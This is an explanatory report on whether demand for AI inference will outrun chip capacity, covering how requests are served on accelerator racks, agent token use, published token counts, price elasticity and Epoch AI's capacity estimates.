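# AI inference demand, limited infrastructure and the pace of deployment

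## What inference uses and what a shortage of it means

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. The developer first trains the model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, over weeks or months of computing. The weights then stay fixed, and each question or document a user submits takes a much smaller amount of additional computing. Inference costs therefore grow with use, unlike the cost of training, which the developer pays once per model.

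Deployment, meaning the use of AI in work and daily life rather than a model's existence or release, therefore depends on how much inference the world's chips can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. If both rates hold for long, either the price of inference will rise or some people who want it at today's price will go without. It is harder to estimate how much that would slow deployment.

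### One request, from the user to the chip and back

Suppose a lawyer pastes a 6,000-word contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the contract is about 8,000 input tokens and a 750-word summary is about 1,000 output tokens. Many models also write "reasoning" tokens before they answer. The lawyer never sees these, but OpenAI bills them as output, and they can make a short answer require much more computation than its length suggests.

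The tokens then travel to a data centre, perhaps in Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the trip takes about 12.5 milliseconds, which is trivial next to the seconds a model needs to write its answer. A chip in Texas can therefore serve Tokyo nearly as well as Dallas, and an analyst can add up capacity across sites with little regard to their location.

At the data centre the request reaches an accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A large model needs many of them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Epoch AI calculates the model's performance on a current Nvidia rack, a cabinet that links 72 accelerators. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside each accelerator. The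 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM and can move 576 terabytes a second between it and the processors.

The work has two stages. In the first, prefill, the rack processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and stores the intermediate results in HBM, in a "KV cache" of about 280 megabytes for this request. Under ideal conditions this takes the whole rack about one millisecond, and arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second stage, decode, the model writes the summary one token at a time, and for every token the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory to the processors. Each pass takes 0.87 milliseconds, so a thousand tokens take 0.87 seconds even without other delays. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this stage, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

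Doing all this for one lawyer would be very wasteful, so operators group requests into batches. A single pass over the weights then produces the next token for every user in the batch. In Epoch AI's idealised example, the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 users share it. But each extra user adds another KV cache for the rack to read, which slows the output each user receives. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no fewer than 35 tokens a second, and at that rate the lawyer's summary takes about half a minute to arrive.

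A rack therefore has no single output figure. Input and output tokens use different parts of the hardware, so they need separate counts. Output also depends heavily on context length, the number of tokens the model has to take into account. A request with 128,000 input tokens carries a KV cache sixteen times as large as the lawyer's. The promised speed matters too. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, simulated a fleet serving three models and found that each token for a user who wanted a fast answer displaced between 1.24 and 1.51 tokens for users who could wait. Inference capacity therefore means the output tokens per second that installed, powered chips can produce for a stated model, context length and speed.

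One of these racks draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt, roughly Seattle's average consumption, would run fewer than ten thousand of them. Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost is typically $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

### Capacity moves over years, demand over days

Nobody can buy a gigawatt of working accelerators for next month. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows a default of 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network before the first part of a site runs. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days, but four months is still a long wait for a provider that needs capacity for new users now.

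In the meantime, a provider can serve more requests with the chips it has. It can take accelerators away from training or from a less popular model, since loading new weights takes seconds to minutes. It can also run bigger batches, which slows everyone's answers, or steer people to a smaller model. These measures help, sometimes a lot, but they redistribute a stock of chips that barely changes from month to month.

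Providers also cannot build up a reserve of inference capacity, as a merchant stores grain. An accelerator-hour that passes without producing tokens is lost, which is why Zhu calls inference capacity perishable. Providers cannot run the chips overnight to prepare the morning's answers, because they do not yet know the questions. Buyers cannot stockpile tokens either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares tokens with e-books and software licences, and points out that a token is used up during inference and has no resale value.

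On one public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day carried 2.6 times the tokens of the quietest. Zhu calculates that a fleet just large enough for that peak would run at 69% of capacity on average. A provider can therefore turn people away every afternoon while nearly a third of its yearly capacity goes unused, and an analyst who compares a year's tokens with a year's capacity would miss the shortage. Several providers charge half price for batches of requests that can wait up to a day, which shifts some load into the quiet hours but doesn't help a fleet that is busy around the clock.

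Demand can change quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed three model releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. Use of each new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its traffic mainly from its own predecessor, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without any visible loss to its rivals, which Fradkin interprets as an expansion of the market. Only an expansion adds tokens, but a replacement can still increase the load on chips if the new model needs more computing per token.

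Fradkin's data exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT, which show the same speed. *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that concerns about capacity arose in July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 Sol. New subscriptions to Kimi K3 stopped the same month, according to *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (ABC News, 2026). *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused sign-ups for its $200 plan in September under the load of another new model, Astra, even though it had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023.

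### When demand has outrun supply

Let D be demand at current prices, meaning the output tokens per second that users would consume if nobody refused them or slowed them down. Let S be inference capacity for the same model, context length and speed. There is a shortage when D is greater than S.

"Demand is growing faster than supply" is a weaker claim than "there is a shortage", and people often confuse the two. If demand (D) starts at one-fifth of supply (S), and D grows tenfold a year while S grows 3.4-fold, the ratio D/S rises about 2.9-fold a year and passes one after roughly eighteen months. Until then there are spare chips and no user has to pay more.

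Providers can never serve more tokens than S. Once a shortage begins, recorded use can therefore grow only as fast as capacity does, and someone who looks only at token counts could mistake the slowdown for a loss of interest in AI.

A provider can end a shortage by raising its price. Some users then cut back or switch to a cheaper model, and the rest get all they want at the new price, which economists call market clearing. The provider can instead keep its price the same and ration access by setting usage limits, using queues or turning away new customers.

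So far the second course seems to be the usual one. Zhu finds that patient customers typically pay half the standard price and priority customers pay double, and that these round multiples do not change with how busy the fleet is. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked weekly prices on OpenRouter. Closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can serve, changed price in 1.8% of weekly observations, compared with 5.5% for open models, which any company with the hardware can offer. For the best-known closed models, then, a shortage is likely to lead to limits or queues well before a price rise, so steady prices are poor evidence of ample capacity.

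Zhu proves, for a single model in a single period, that a provider who rations scarce capacity by selling it below the market-clearing price forgoes the difference between the two prices on every token sold. The customers who are served keep that difference. Customers who would have paid more can be turned away, so the tokens do not necessarily go to the people who value them most.

### How far the price would have to rise

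The size of the clearing price depends on price elasticity, e: the percentage by which use rises when price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, then at a new price p users want D × (p/p₀)^(−e) tokens, where p₀ is the current price. Setting that equal to S and solving gives

p/p₀ = (D/S)^(1/e)

If a market starts in balance, and demand at the old price then grows 10-fold while capacity grows 3.4-fold, the gap D/S is 10/3.4, or 2.9. If the price stayed fixed, providers could serve only 34% of the tokens that users want. To clear the market, the price would have to rise as follows.

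| Elasticity e | Price rises by a factor of | Total spending rises by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 29 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

The result is very sensitive to e, and nobody knows e well. The most careful estimates come from Demirer and colleagues, who compared companies selling the same open model at different prices and found elasticities of 1.08 to 1.11. These figures measure how readily customers switch between sellers of an identical product. Customers who switch still use tokens, so the elasticity of the whole market has to be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues judge it to be substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, with hobbyists seeking low prices and companies paying more for critical tasks. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that e will fall further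 as more demand comes from business software and machines that need answers in real time, which would make prices swing more widely, as they do in electricity markets.

This evidence suggests a short-run e below one, which corresponds to the top row of the table. That row is not realistic for a full year, because it implies that users spend 29 times as much, and many would run out of budget or switch to a smaller model long before then. Demirer and colleagues also stress that their estimates cover the short run and that firms take time to decide how much AI to use. Over a year, an e near one is probably a better guess, or two in a market where users find substitutes easily. The formula also assumes that demand starts at full capacity. If it starts at a fifth of capacity, the same year of growth raises it only to about 59%, and the price need not rise.

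An analyst who wants to know whether demand will outrun supply has to estimate D and S. A sensible order is to measure demand first, then calculate how many tokens the installed chips can produce. The next step is to forecast how many more chips and how much memory manufacturers can make, add the time it takes to build and power data centres, and estimate how much of this capacity buyers will commit to before they know the demand. Rental prices and rationing then help the analyst check whether a shortage exists and who bears it. Finally, the analyst considers efficiency gains, how much useful work the tokens can do, and whether compute is what limits deployment.

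## Measuring the demand for tokens

Demand for tokens equals the number of users multiplied by the number of tasks per user and the number of tokens per task. These three factors have grown at very different rates.

The number of users depends mostly on access, cost and habit, and it has a ceiling. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that monthly users of Google's chatbot app rose 54% in the year to October 2026, from 650 million to over a billion. That is fast growth for such a large app, but a further tenfold rise would exceed the world's population.

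The number of tasks per user depends on what models can do and whether a person has to start each task. Agents are programs in which a model plans and carries out a job over many steps, and a schedule or another program can start them instead of a person. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia argues that the world's population therefore does not limit demand, which is "limited by how many bots we decide to spin".

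Tokens per task grow when people paste in longer documents and when models reason before they answer. *State of AI* found that by late 2025 the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown about fourfold and the average answer about threefold, and that reasoning models handled over half of all tokens. Agents have since increased tokens per task much further.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so an agent resends the whole history of its work at every step. Suppose the lawyer with the 8,000-token contract wants more than a 1,000-token summary, and asks an agent to check each clause against the firm's older contracts. The agent calls the model 50 times. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and a search returns another 800, so the history grows by 1,000. The first call reads 8,000 tokens, the second 9,000 and the fiftieth 57,000, which adds up to

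50 × 8,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,625,000 input tokens

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that took 100 steps would read 5.75 million tokens, three and a half times as many.

Most of this is rereading. If the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous step, it can skip the prefill work for everything the model has already read, though cached tokens still take up memory and bandwidth. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, gives average prices that can serve as rough weights. An uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token.

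| | Chat summary | Agent, 50 steps | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input read for the first time | 8,000 | 57,000 | 7 |
| Input reread from cache | 0 | 1,568,000 | |
| Output | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| All tokens | 9,000 | 1,635,000 | 182 |
| Cost, in cached-token units | 92,000 | 2,304,000 | 25 |

So the agent uses 182 times the tokens, at 25 times the cost, to write 10 times as much. Anyone who quotes a multiple for agents needs to say whether it measures tokens, cost or output, and how long the task was. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy* cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that agents consume 1,200 times the compute of chat. On the assumptions above, and if prices track compute, an agent would reach that multiple after about 450 steps. Some agents run that long, but such tasks are not typical.

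Actual traffic shows the same pattern. OpenRouter classifies its customers' API keys (the credentials software uses to call a model) by their behavior, such as how often they use tools and how quickly one request follows another. In October 2026, the average request from an agent-like key carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 from a human-like one, and 99% of the agents' tokens were input. By November, agent-like keys sent 79% of all tokens, up from 19% in December 2025, but they made only 21% of the requests and accounted for 54% of the spending. The labels are approximate, since a person may be closely supervising a key that behaves like an agent.

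OpenRouter's token total rose 25-fold, while tokens per request roughly doubled, from the 6,800 that Epoch AI takes from *State of AI* for the year before to about 15,000 in the 2026 data. The number of requests must therefore have risen about elevenfold. That isn't the same as elevenfold growth in tasks, because an agent can make dozens of requests to complete one task.

### What companies report

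The most direct measure is the token counts that companies publish. In May 2026 Epoch AI used two figures: Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its platforms, and Exponential View put the world total at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI estimated that both were growing about tenfold a year.

Google's number corresponds to the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That total covers every consumer and developer product the company runs. Google's API, through which other companies' software calls its models, handled 16 billion tokens a minute in early 2026, or 22% of the total. Much of the rest probably comes from the AI summaries that Google places above search results, whether or not users asked for them.

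The tenfold rate looks high for Google. According to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, Google's monthly token count more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion. The May count was therefore somewhat below 490 trillion, and it grew about sevenfold over the following year. The annual rate was closer to fivefold between autumn 2025, when the count was 1.3 quadrillion, and May 2026.

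Later figures for the API are consistent with the slower pace. Rijo lists 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then 10, 16 and 22 billion in the next three quarters, and nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is perhaps the best series available, because one company has counted the same thing for five quarters.

Other providers have grown faster. Broadband Breakfast reports that usage of OpenAI's API rose from 6 million tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in March 2026. The first number must be a mistake for 6 billion, the rate OpenAI announced at its developer day that October. With that correction, usage grew 2.5-fold in five months, or about ninefold a year. OpenRouter processed 39 times as many tokens in one week of November 2026 as in the same week a year earlier. But a marketplace like OpenRouter can grow by drawing customers away from the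 developers' own APIs, which adds nothing to world demand.

| Measure | Period | Growth over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app, monthly users | to October 2026 | 1.5-fold |
| Google API, tokens | to third quarter 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Google, all products, tokens | to May 2026 | about 7-fold |
| OpenRouter, spending | year to November 2026 | 9-fold |
| World total, Exponential View | to early 2026 | about 10-fold |
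| OpenRouter, tokens | one week, November 2026 | 39-fold |

Estimates of world token use are much less certain than any one company's count. *AI token demand shattering forecasts*, an article from the investment site I/O Fund, cites a May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimate of 5.6 quadrillion tokens a month and another estimate of 11 quadrillion. Exponential View's figure of 40 quadrillion a quarter is about 13 quadrillion a month, yet Kostov cites over 30 quadrillion a month from the same group. The lowest estimate, 5.6 quadrillion, is hard to believe. *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026) reports that China alone was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day by July, or 4.2 quadrillion a month, and adding Google's 3.2 quadrillion brings the total to 7.4 quadrillion.

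Traffic to a newly launched model can also look like new demand when users have only switched from older models. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Google's new model reached that total within about sixteen days of its release in November. That is about 4.3 billion tokens a minute, a seventh of what the whole API had been handling. Nobody outside Google knows how much of this traffic moved from its older models.

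### From a token count to a load on chips

The Decoder objects that Google's token totals mostly reflect computing effort and have little to do with how much people use AI or what they get from it. Computing effort is the right thing to measure when judging a shortage, but a raw token count measures it badly.

The published totals very likely combine input and output tokens, whereas inference capacity is a rate of output. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token, which implies that Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second include about 130 million output tokens. The result depends heavily on this ratio. Exponential View's total of 5 billion tokens a second implies 560 million output tokens at eight to one, 195 million at the 25 to one that Epoch AI uses for coding agents, and only 50 million if 99% of tokens are input, as they are for agents on OpenRouter. As agents account for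 more of the traffic, total tokens can therefore grow much faster than output tokens. However, each output token from an agent requires more memory traffic because the context is longer.

Few companies report how many of their input tokens come from a cache. In the lawyer's example the share is 96%, and a provider that stopped caching would do 28 times as much prefill work for the same number of tokens.

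Model size matters at least as much. A token from a small model that summarises search results may take a tiny fraction of the computing that a trillion-weight model needs. Google doesn't publish its mix of models, and that mix changes. In October 2026, Rijo reports, Google limited free users of the Gemini app to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could previously choose. If those people used the app as much as before, the token count would stay the same while the load on Google's chips fell. On OpenRouter, open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

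### What revenue adds

Revenue reflects some of the differences between tokens, because customers pay more for output, for uncached input and usually for larger models. According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, users of generative AI paid $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Divided across 40 quadrillion tokens, that averages 75 cents per million. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year, and cites an Exponential View estimate that the whole market is approaching $200 billion.

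Spending on tokens has grown more slowly than token use. On OpenRouter, paid tokens rose 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, while spending on them rose 8.4-fold because the average price per token fell 84%. The price fell partly because customers moved to smaller models and read more tokens from cache, so the load on chips grew less than the token count. Lower serving costs and thinner margins also reduced the price, so the load may well have grown more than spending. The growth in tokens and the growth in spending are better treated as rough upper and lower bounds on the growth in load than averaged.

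Revenue also leaves out use that nobody pays for directly, such as search summaries and free chatbots. Nor does it show how much heavy subscribers consume, because someone who pays $20 or $200 a month can use more tokens, up to the plan's limit, at no extra charge. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of serving these users, part of their demand exists only because the provider subsidizes it. Hale reports that AI companies are moving towards charging by consumption, which would remove some of this subsidized use even if interest in AI stayed the same.

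Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of the company's revenue. Comparing demand with capacity requires a measure of demand for a fixed model at a fixed price, but revenue shifts to new models so quickly that hardly anyone can observe this for a whole year. Azhar also finds that growth was slowing but still very high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dates the slowdown to the third quarter and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth.

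### Extrapolating from software engineers

Another approach is to estimate how many tokens a profession would use if everyone in it used as many as its heaviest users. Epoch AI did this for software engineers, using figures from Meta and Apple.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23.5 million per person per day. At 25 input tokens for each output token, about 0.9 million of those daily tokens are output.

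Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. To convert this into a number of tokens, Epoch AI again assumes 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, with 80% of the input at the cached price. It calculates that $300 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, a large Anthropic model, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. That implies about 6 cents per request for Opus and 1.2 cents for Kimi.

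The world has about 30 million software engineers. In a mid-2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47% of developers said they used AI every day. That makes about 14 million daily users.

| | Meta's use | Apple's limit, Opus prices | Apple's limit, Kimi prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens per person per day | 0.9 million | 5 million | 25 million |
| For 14.1 million engineers, per day | 13 trillion | 71 trillion | 353 trillion |
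| Per second | 150 million | 820 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds this range to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 to 50 million, which would widen the range to between 100 million and 6.8 billion.

The top of the range is not believable as demand today. It depends on treating a spending limit as average spending, and on assuming that an engineer who switches to a model five times cheaper will use five times as many tokens. It would also cost too much. If 14.1 million people spent $300 on each of 250 working days, the total would exceed $1 trillion a year, about five times what the world pays for generative AI. Even Meta's rate of use would cost about $280 billion a year at Opus prices, though only $56 billion at Kimi's.

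According to SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting our conversations*, the ride-hailing company Uber used up its annual budget for two coding agents in four months and then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, with exceptions on request. At 6 cents a request, that limit buys about 0.8 million output tokens a day, close to Meta's average. The limit still places Uber in the top tenth of 70,000 American businesses for AI spending per employee, according to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*. So the low end of Epoch AI's range already assumes that engineers everywhere use AI about as heavily as engineers at the companies that spend the most on it.

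Some of that heavy use was also for show. In early 2026, many news stories described "tokenmaxxing", in which staff run up their token counts because managers track the numbers or set targets. Meta's month falls in that period. OpenRouter suggests that the practice has since become less common, as weekly spending has lagged behind token growth since early October. SemiAnalysis doubts that tighter budgets will reduce the total much, because it estimates that the top tenth of customers bring in most of the revenue and considers them very unlikely to cut back this year.

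Other errors push the estimate down. The 47% is more than a year old, Meta's average includes staff who write no code, and engineers aren't the only people who run agents. The range is probably best read as what demand could become if the heaviest users' habits spread and prices fell enough for everyone else to afford them.

### Use that supply already limits

Token counts, revenue and Meta's total measure only the demand that providers met, and there is good evidence that providers turned work away. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, in early 2026 to free computing capacity for its main services, and that users of Anthropic's coding agent hit their limits sooner than expected in April. It also reports that Google's chief executive was warning as early as November 2025 that a lack of compute was holding back growth. Google's fivefold growth may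 therefore reflect its supply of chips as much as its customers' demand.

Counting refused requests would not accurately measure unmet demand. Software usually retries a refused request, so one unserved task can produce dozens of refusals. People who have learned the limit stop asking, so their unmet demand is not counted at all.

Recorded growth therefore understates growth in demand wherever supply was short, and overstates it to the extent that the added tokens came from caches and small models. Nobody has published the data that would show which error is larger, and any estimate from about fourfold to tenfold a year seems defensible. In the earlier example, where demand starts at a fifth of capacity, a shortage arrives in about eighteen months if demand grows tenfold a year, but takes more than five years at the 4.6-fold rate of Google's API.

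## Calculating how many tokens the installed chips can produce

No company publishes S, the output tokens per second that its chips could produce, so analysts calculate it from the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks by the end of 2025. It then calculates how many tokens they could produce if all of them served Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model from the lawyer's example.

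### How long one batch takes

At every stage a rack has to do arithmetic and move data between memory and processors. The two can largely happen at once, so Epoch AI assumes that a stage lasts as long as the slower of them:

time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

For the prefill of a batch of B users, each with L input tokens,

arithmetic time = B × L × (2N/F₄ + a/F₈)

memory time = (W + B × K)/M

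N is the number of weights that process each token. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. Attention, the step that relates a token to the ones before it, takes another *a* operations per token. F₄ is the rack's speed at four-bit precision, which the weights use, and F₈ is its speed at eight-bit precision, which attention uses. W is the size of the weights, K is the size of one user's KV cache, and M is the memory bandwidth.

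Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it sends each token through only a small part of the network. N is therefore 32 billion rather than a trillion. W is still the full 500 gigabytes, because the tokens in a large batch together use almost every part of the network.

For each token, the model computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers that attention uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these lists. Because attention for each token covers all the tokens before it, the work per token grows in proportion to the context length, and the attention work for a whole prompt grows roughly with the square of its length.

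For the lawyer's 8,000-token contract, multiplying by the weights takes 8,000 × 2 × 32 billion = 512 trillion operations. A GB200 rack performs 720 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, so this takes 0.71 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds however many users share the batch, and writing each user's cache adds 0.0005 milliseconds. The arithmetic and memory times are nearly equal for one user, but with a hundred users the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the memory traffic still takes less than one, so arithmetic limits prefill.

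In decode, rereading the weights and caches for a 1,000-token answer takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.3B milliseconds. For a single user, the memory traffic therefore takes nearly 3,000 times as long as the arithmetic. (Epoch AI gives 0.3 milliseconds as the time for a single step and later uses 0.5 in its formula. Recomputing gives about 0.3 for the whole answer, which is the value used here and below.)

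Kimi's designers took advantage of this imbalance by storing the model's keys and values in compressed form. This roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic in decode but makes the cache much smaller, which is worthwhile as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle.

### Using the idle hardware

Operators can go further and give the arithmetic units other work during decode. In chunked prefill, the rack processes pieces of the next batch's prompts while it writes the current batch's answers. A full cycle then lasts as long as the larger of the two totals, in milliseconds:

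cycle time = max(1.3B, 869 + 0.5B)

Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens per user, so the rack's output is 1,000 × B divided by the cycle time.

| Users in the batch | Rack output, tokens per second | Speed for each user, tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,090 | 770,000 | 706 |
| 4,000 | 770,000 | 192 |

Up to about 1,090 users, adding more barely slows anyone down. (Epoch AI's rounding gives the earlier figure of about 870.) Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, and a bigger batch only slows everyone down. Without the overlap, 1,090 users would get a combined total of about 435,000 tokens a second.

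Speculative decoding also eases the memory limit. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Each correct guess saves a reading of the weights. Epoch AI puts the gain at threefold for decode and 1.6- to 2-fold for the whole request, since prefill doesn't benefit. The gain disappears once arithmetic is the limit. Speculative decoding therefore wouldn't raise the ceiling in the table above, but the rack would reach it with a few hundred users instead of a thousand.

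### From the formula to real racks

Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for attention work that overlaps less neatly, gives 610,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack in one passage and 640,000 in another. Real racks produce fewer tokens because chips wait for each other, software schedules work imperfectly, and some parts of the network get more tokens than others.

To estimate these losses, Epoch AI used 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, from the public benchmark InferenceX. The values that best reproduced the measured delay before the first token and the time per token after that were 65% of the advertised arithmetic speed, 30% of the advertised memory bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI could separate these effects because the fixed delay matters most in small batches and arithmetic efficiency in large ones.

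With these losses, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second. At the minimum speed of 35 tokens a second each, it would serve about 11,400 users at once. This is far more than in the ideal case, because a larger batch spreads the fixed delay over more users. Their caches would fill about 3.4 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes.

Multiplying by 27,000 racks gives 10.8 billion tokens a second. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed, so if its output rises in proportion, the 21,000 GB300 racks add 12.6 billion. Epoch AI rounds the total to 20 billion and repeats the calculation for longer prompts.

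| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Input tokens read per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

The racks process almost the same amount of input in the top two rows. They generate less output in the second row mainly because each answer requires more input. At 128,000 tokens, attention accounts for most of the computation, and input processing also slows down.

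Measured speeds give reason for caution about the 20 billion figure. In a test by SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind InferenceX, GB200 racks processed 8,980 tokens per second per chip at the same request size, with each user receiving 64 tokens a second. That total includes input tokens. Only a ninth of it is output, which comes to about 72,000 output tokens a second for 72 chips. Epoch AI's figure is more than five times as high. The faster service to each user in the test explains part of the gap, but at 64 tokens a second the calibrated formula would still give around 300,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest Kimi tests it had were substantially smaller than a full rack, so its figure for a rack is an extrapolation.

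Software also makes a large difference on identical chips. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, a ranking from August 2026, lists the GB200 at only 4,594 tokens per second per chip, even though each user gets a slower 50 tokens a second, which normally allows more total output. It puts the GB300 22% ahead. If every GB200 rack matched the better result and every GB300 rack beat it by 22%, the world total would be about 3.8 billion output tokens a second. That estimate is probably too low if users accept 35 tokens a second, but it is based on what engineers have achieved with the hardware so far.

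### Why agents don't fit the long-context figure

Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas most of an agent's input comes from the cache.

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests on a commercial agent platform with over 10,000 GPUs. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and the median share of input from cache was 98.1%. By the formulas above, a GB200 rack needs about 28 milliseconds to read 70,000 tokens from scratch, but only half a millisecond if 98.1% of them are in the cache. Even after the efficiency losses, caching would let the rack answer roughly ten times as many of these requests. The capacity of 0.5 billion at 128,000 tokens therefore applies to people who paste in a long new document each time, and greatly understates the racks' capacity for agents.

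The caches do have to stay in memory between calls. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compares two Nvidia chips that differ mainly in memory by replaying recorded coding sessions on them. The chip with 50% more HBM served 384 sessions at once and had 91% of the input cached in HBM. The other served 196 and had 73% cached there, with nearly 20% more in slower memory outside the accelerator. For agents, then, both the size and the speed of memory can limit output while arithmetic units are idle.

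The mix of requests also matters for ordinary traffic. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) studied one peak hour of regional traffic at Microsoft. The longest requests made up less than 9% of the total but occupied over 60% of the GPUs, and each needed about 26 times as much hardware as a short one. A 10% increase in traffic would require 2.75% more hardware if all the new requests were short and 71.5% more if all were long. A forecast that multiplies the number of requests by the average hardware needed per request can therefore be badly wrong within a year.

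*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers all 6.1 billion requests made to one inference platform over a year. The platform processed 35.8 trillion input tokens and generated 2.5 trillion output tokens, a ratio of about 14 to one, compared with eight to one in Epoch AI's short requests. Inputs grew longer over the year and outputs shorter.

### What the total counts

Epoch AI counts only the GB200 and GB300 racks, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Google's TPUs, Amazon's chips and older Nvidia models account for most of the rest. But Epoch AI also assumes that all the racks are used for inference. These two simplifications cancel out if inference gets 40% of the world's computing power and the other chips are about as good at it.

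Some of the racks were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind such counts, tracks chips that manufacturers have delivered, which take more time to install.

Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the leading closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per token to run, and the same racks running it would produce about a quarter as many tokens. But much of the world's traffic goes to models far smaller than Kimi, so a single correction for model size could be wrong in either direction.

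Every real fleet also serves more than one model. *C2CServe* (2026) tests a way of sharing chips using three weeks of traffic from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the median of 89 models was idle 96% of the time. An operator can keep little-used models ready on chips that are mostly idle, or load them on request, which makes users wait.

### How fast capacity grows

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the installed chips' total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Over several years the slower-growing of the two limits growth in capacity, so Epoch projected that capacity for a fixed model and context length would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, token capacity would rise from 20 billion in late 2025 to 68 billion by late 2026.

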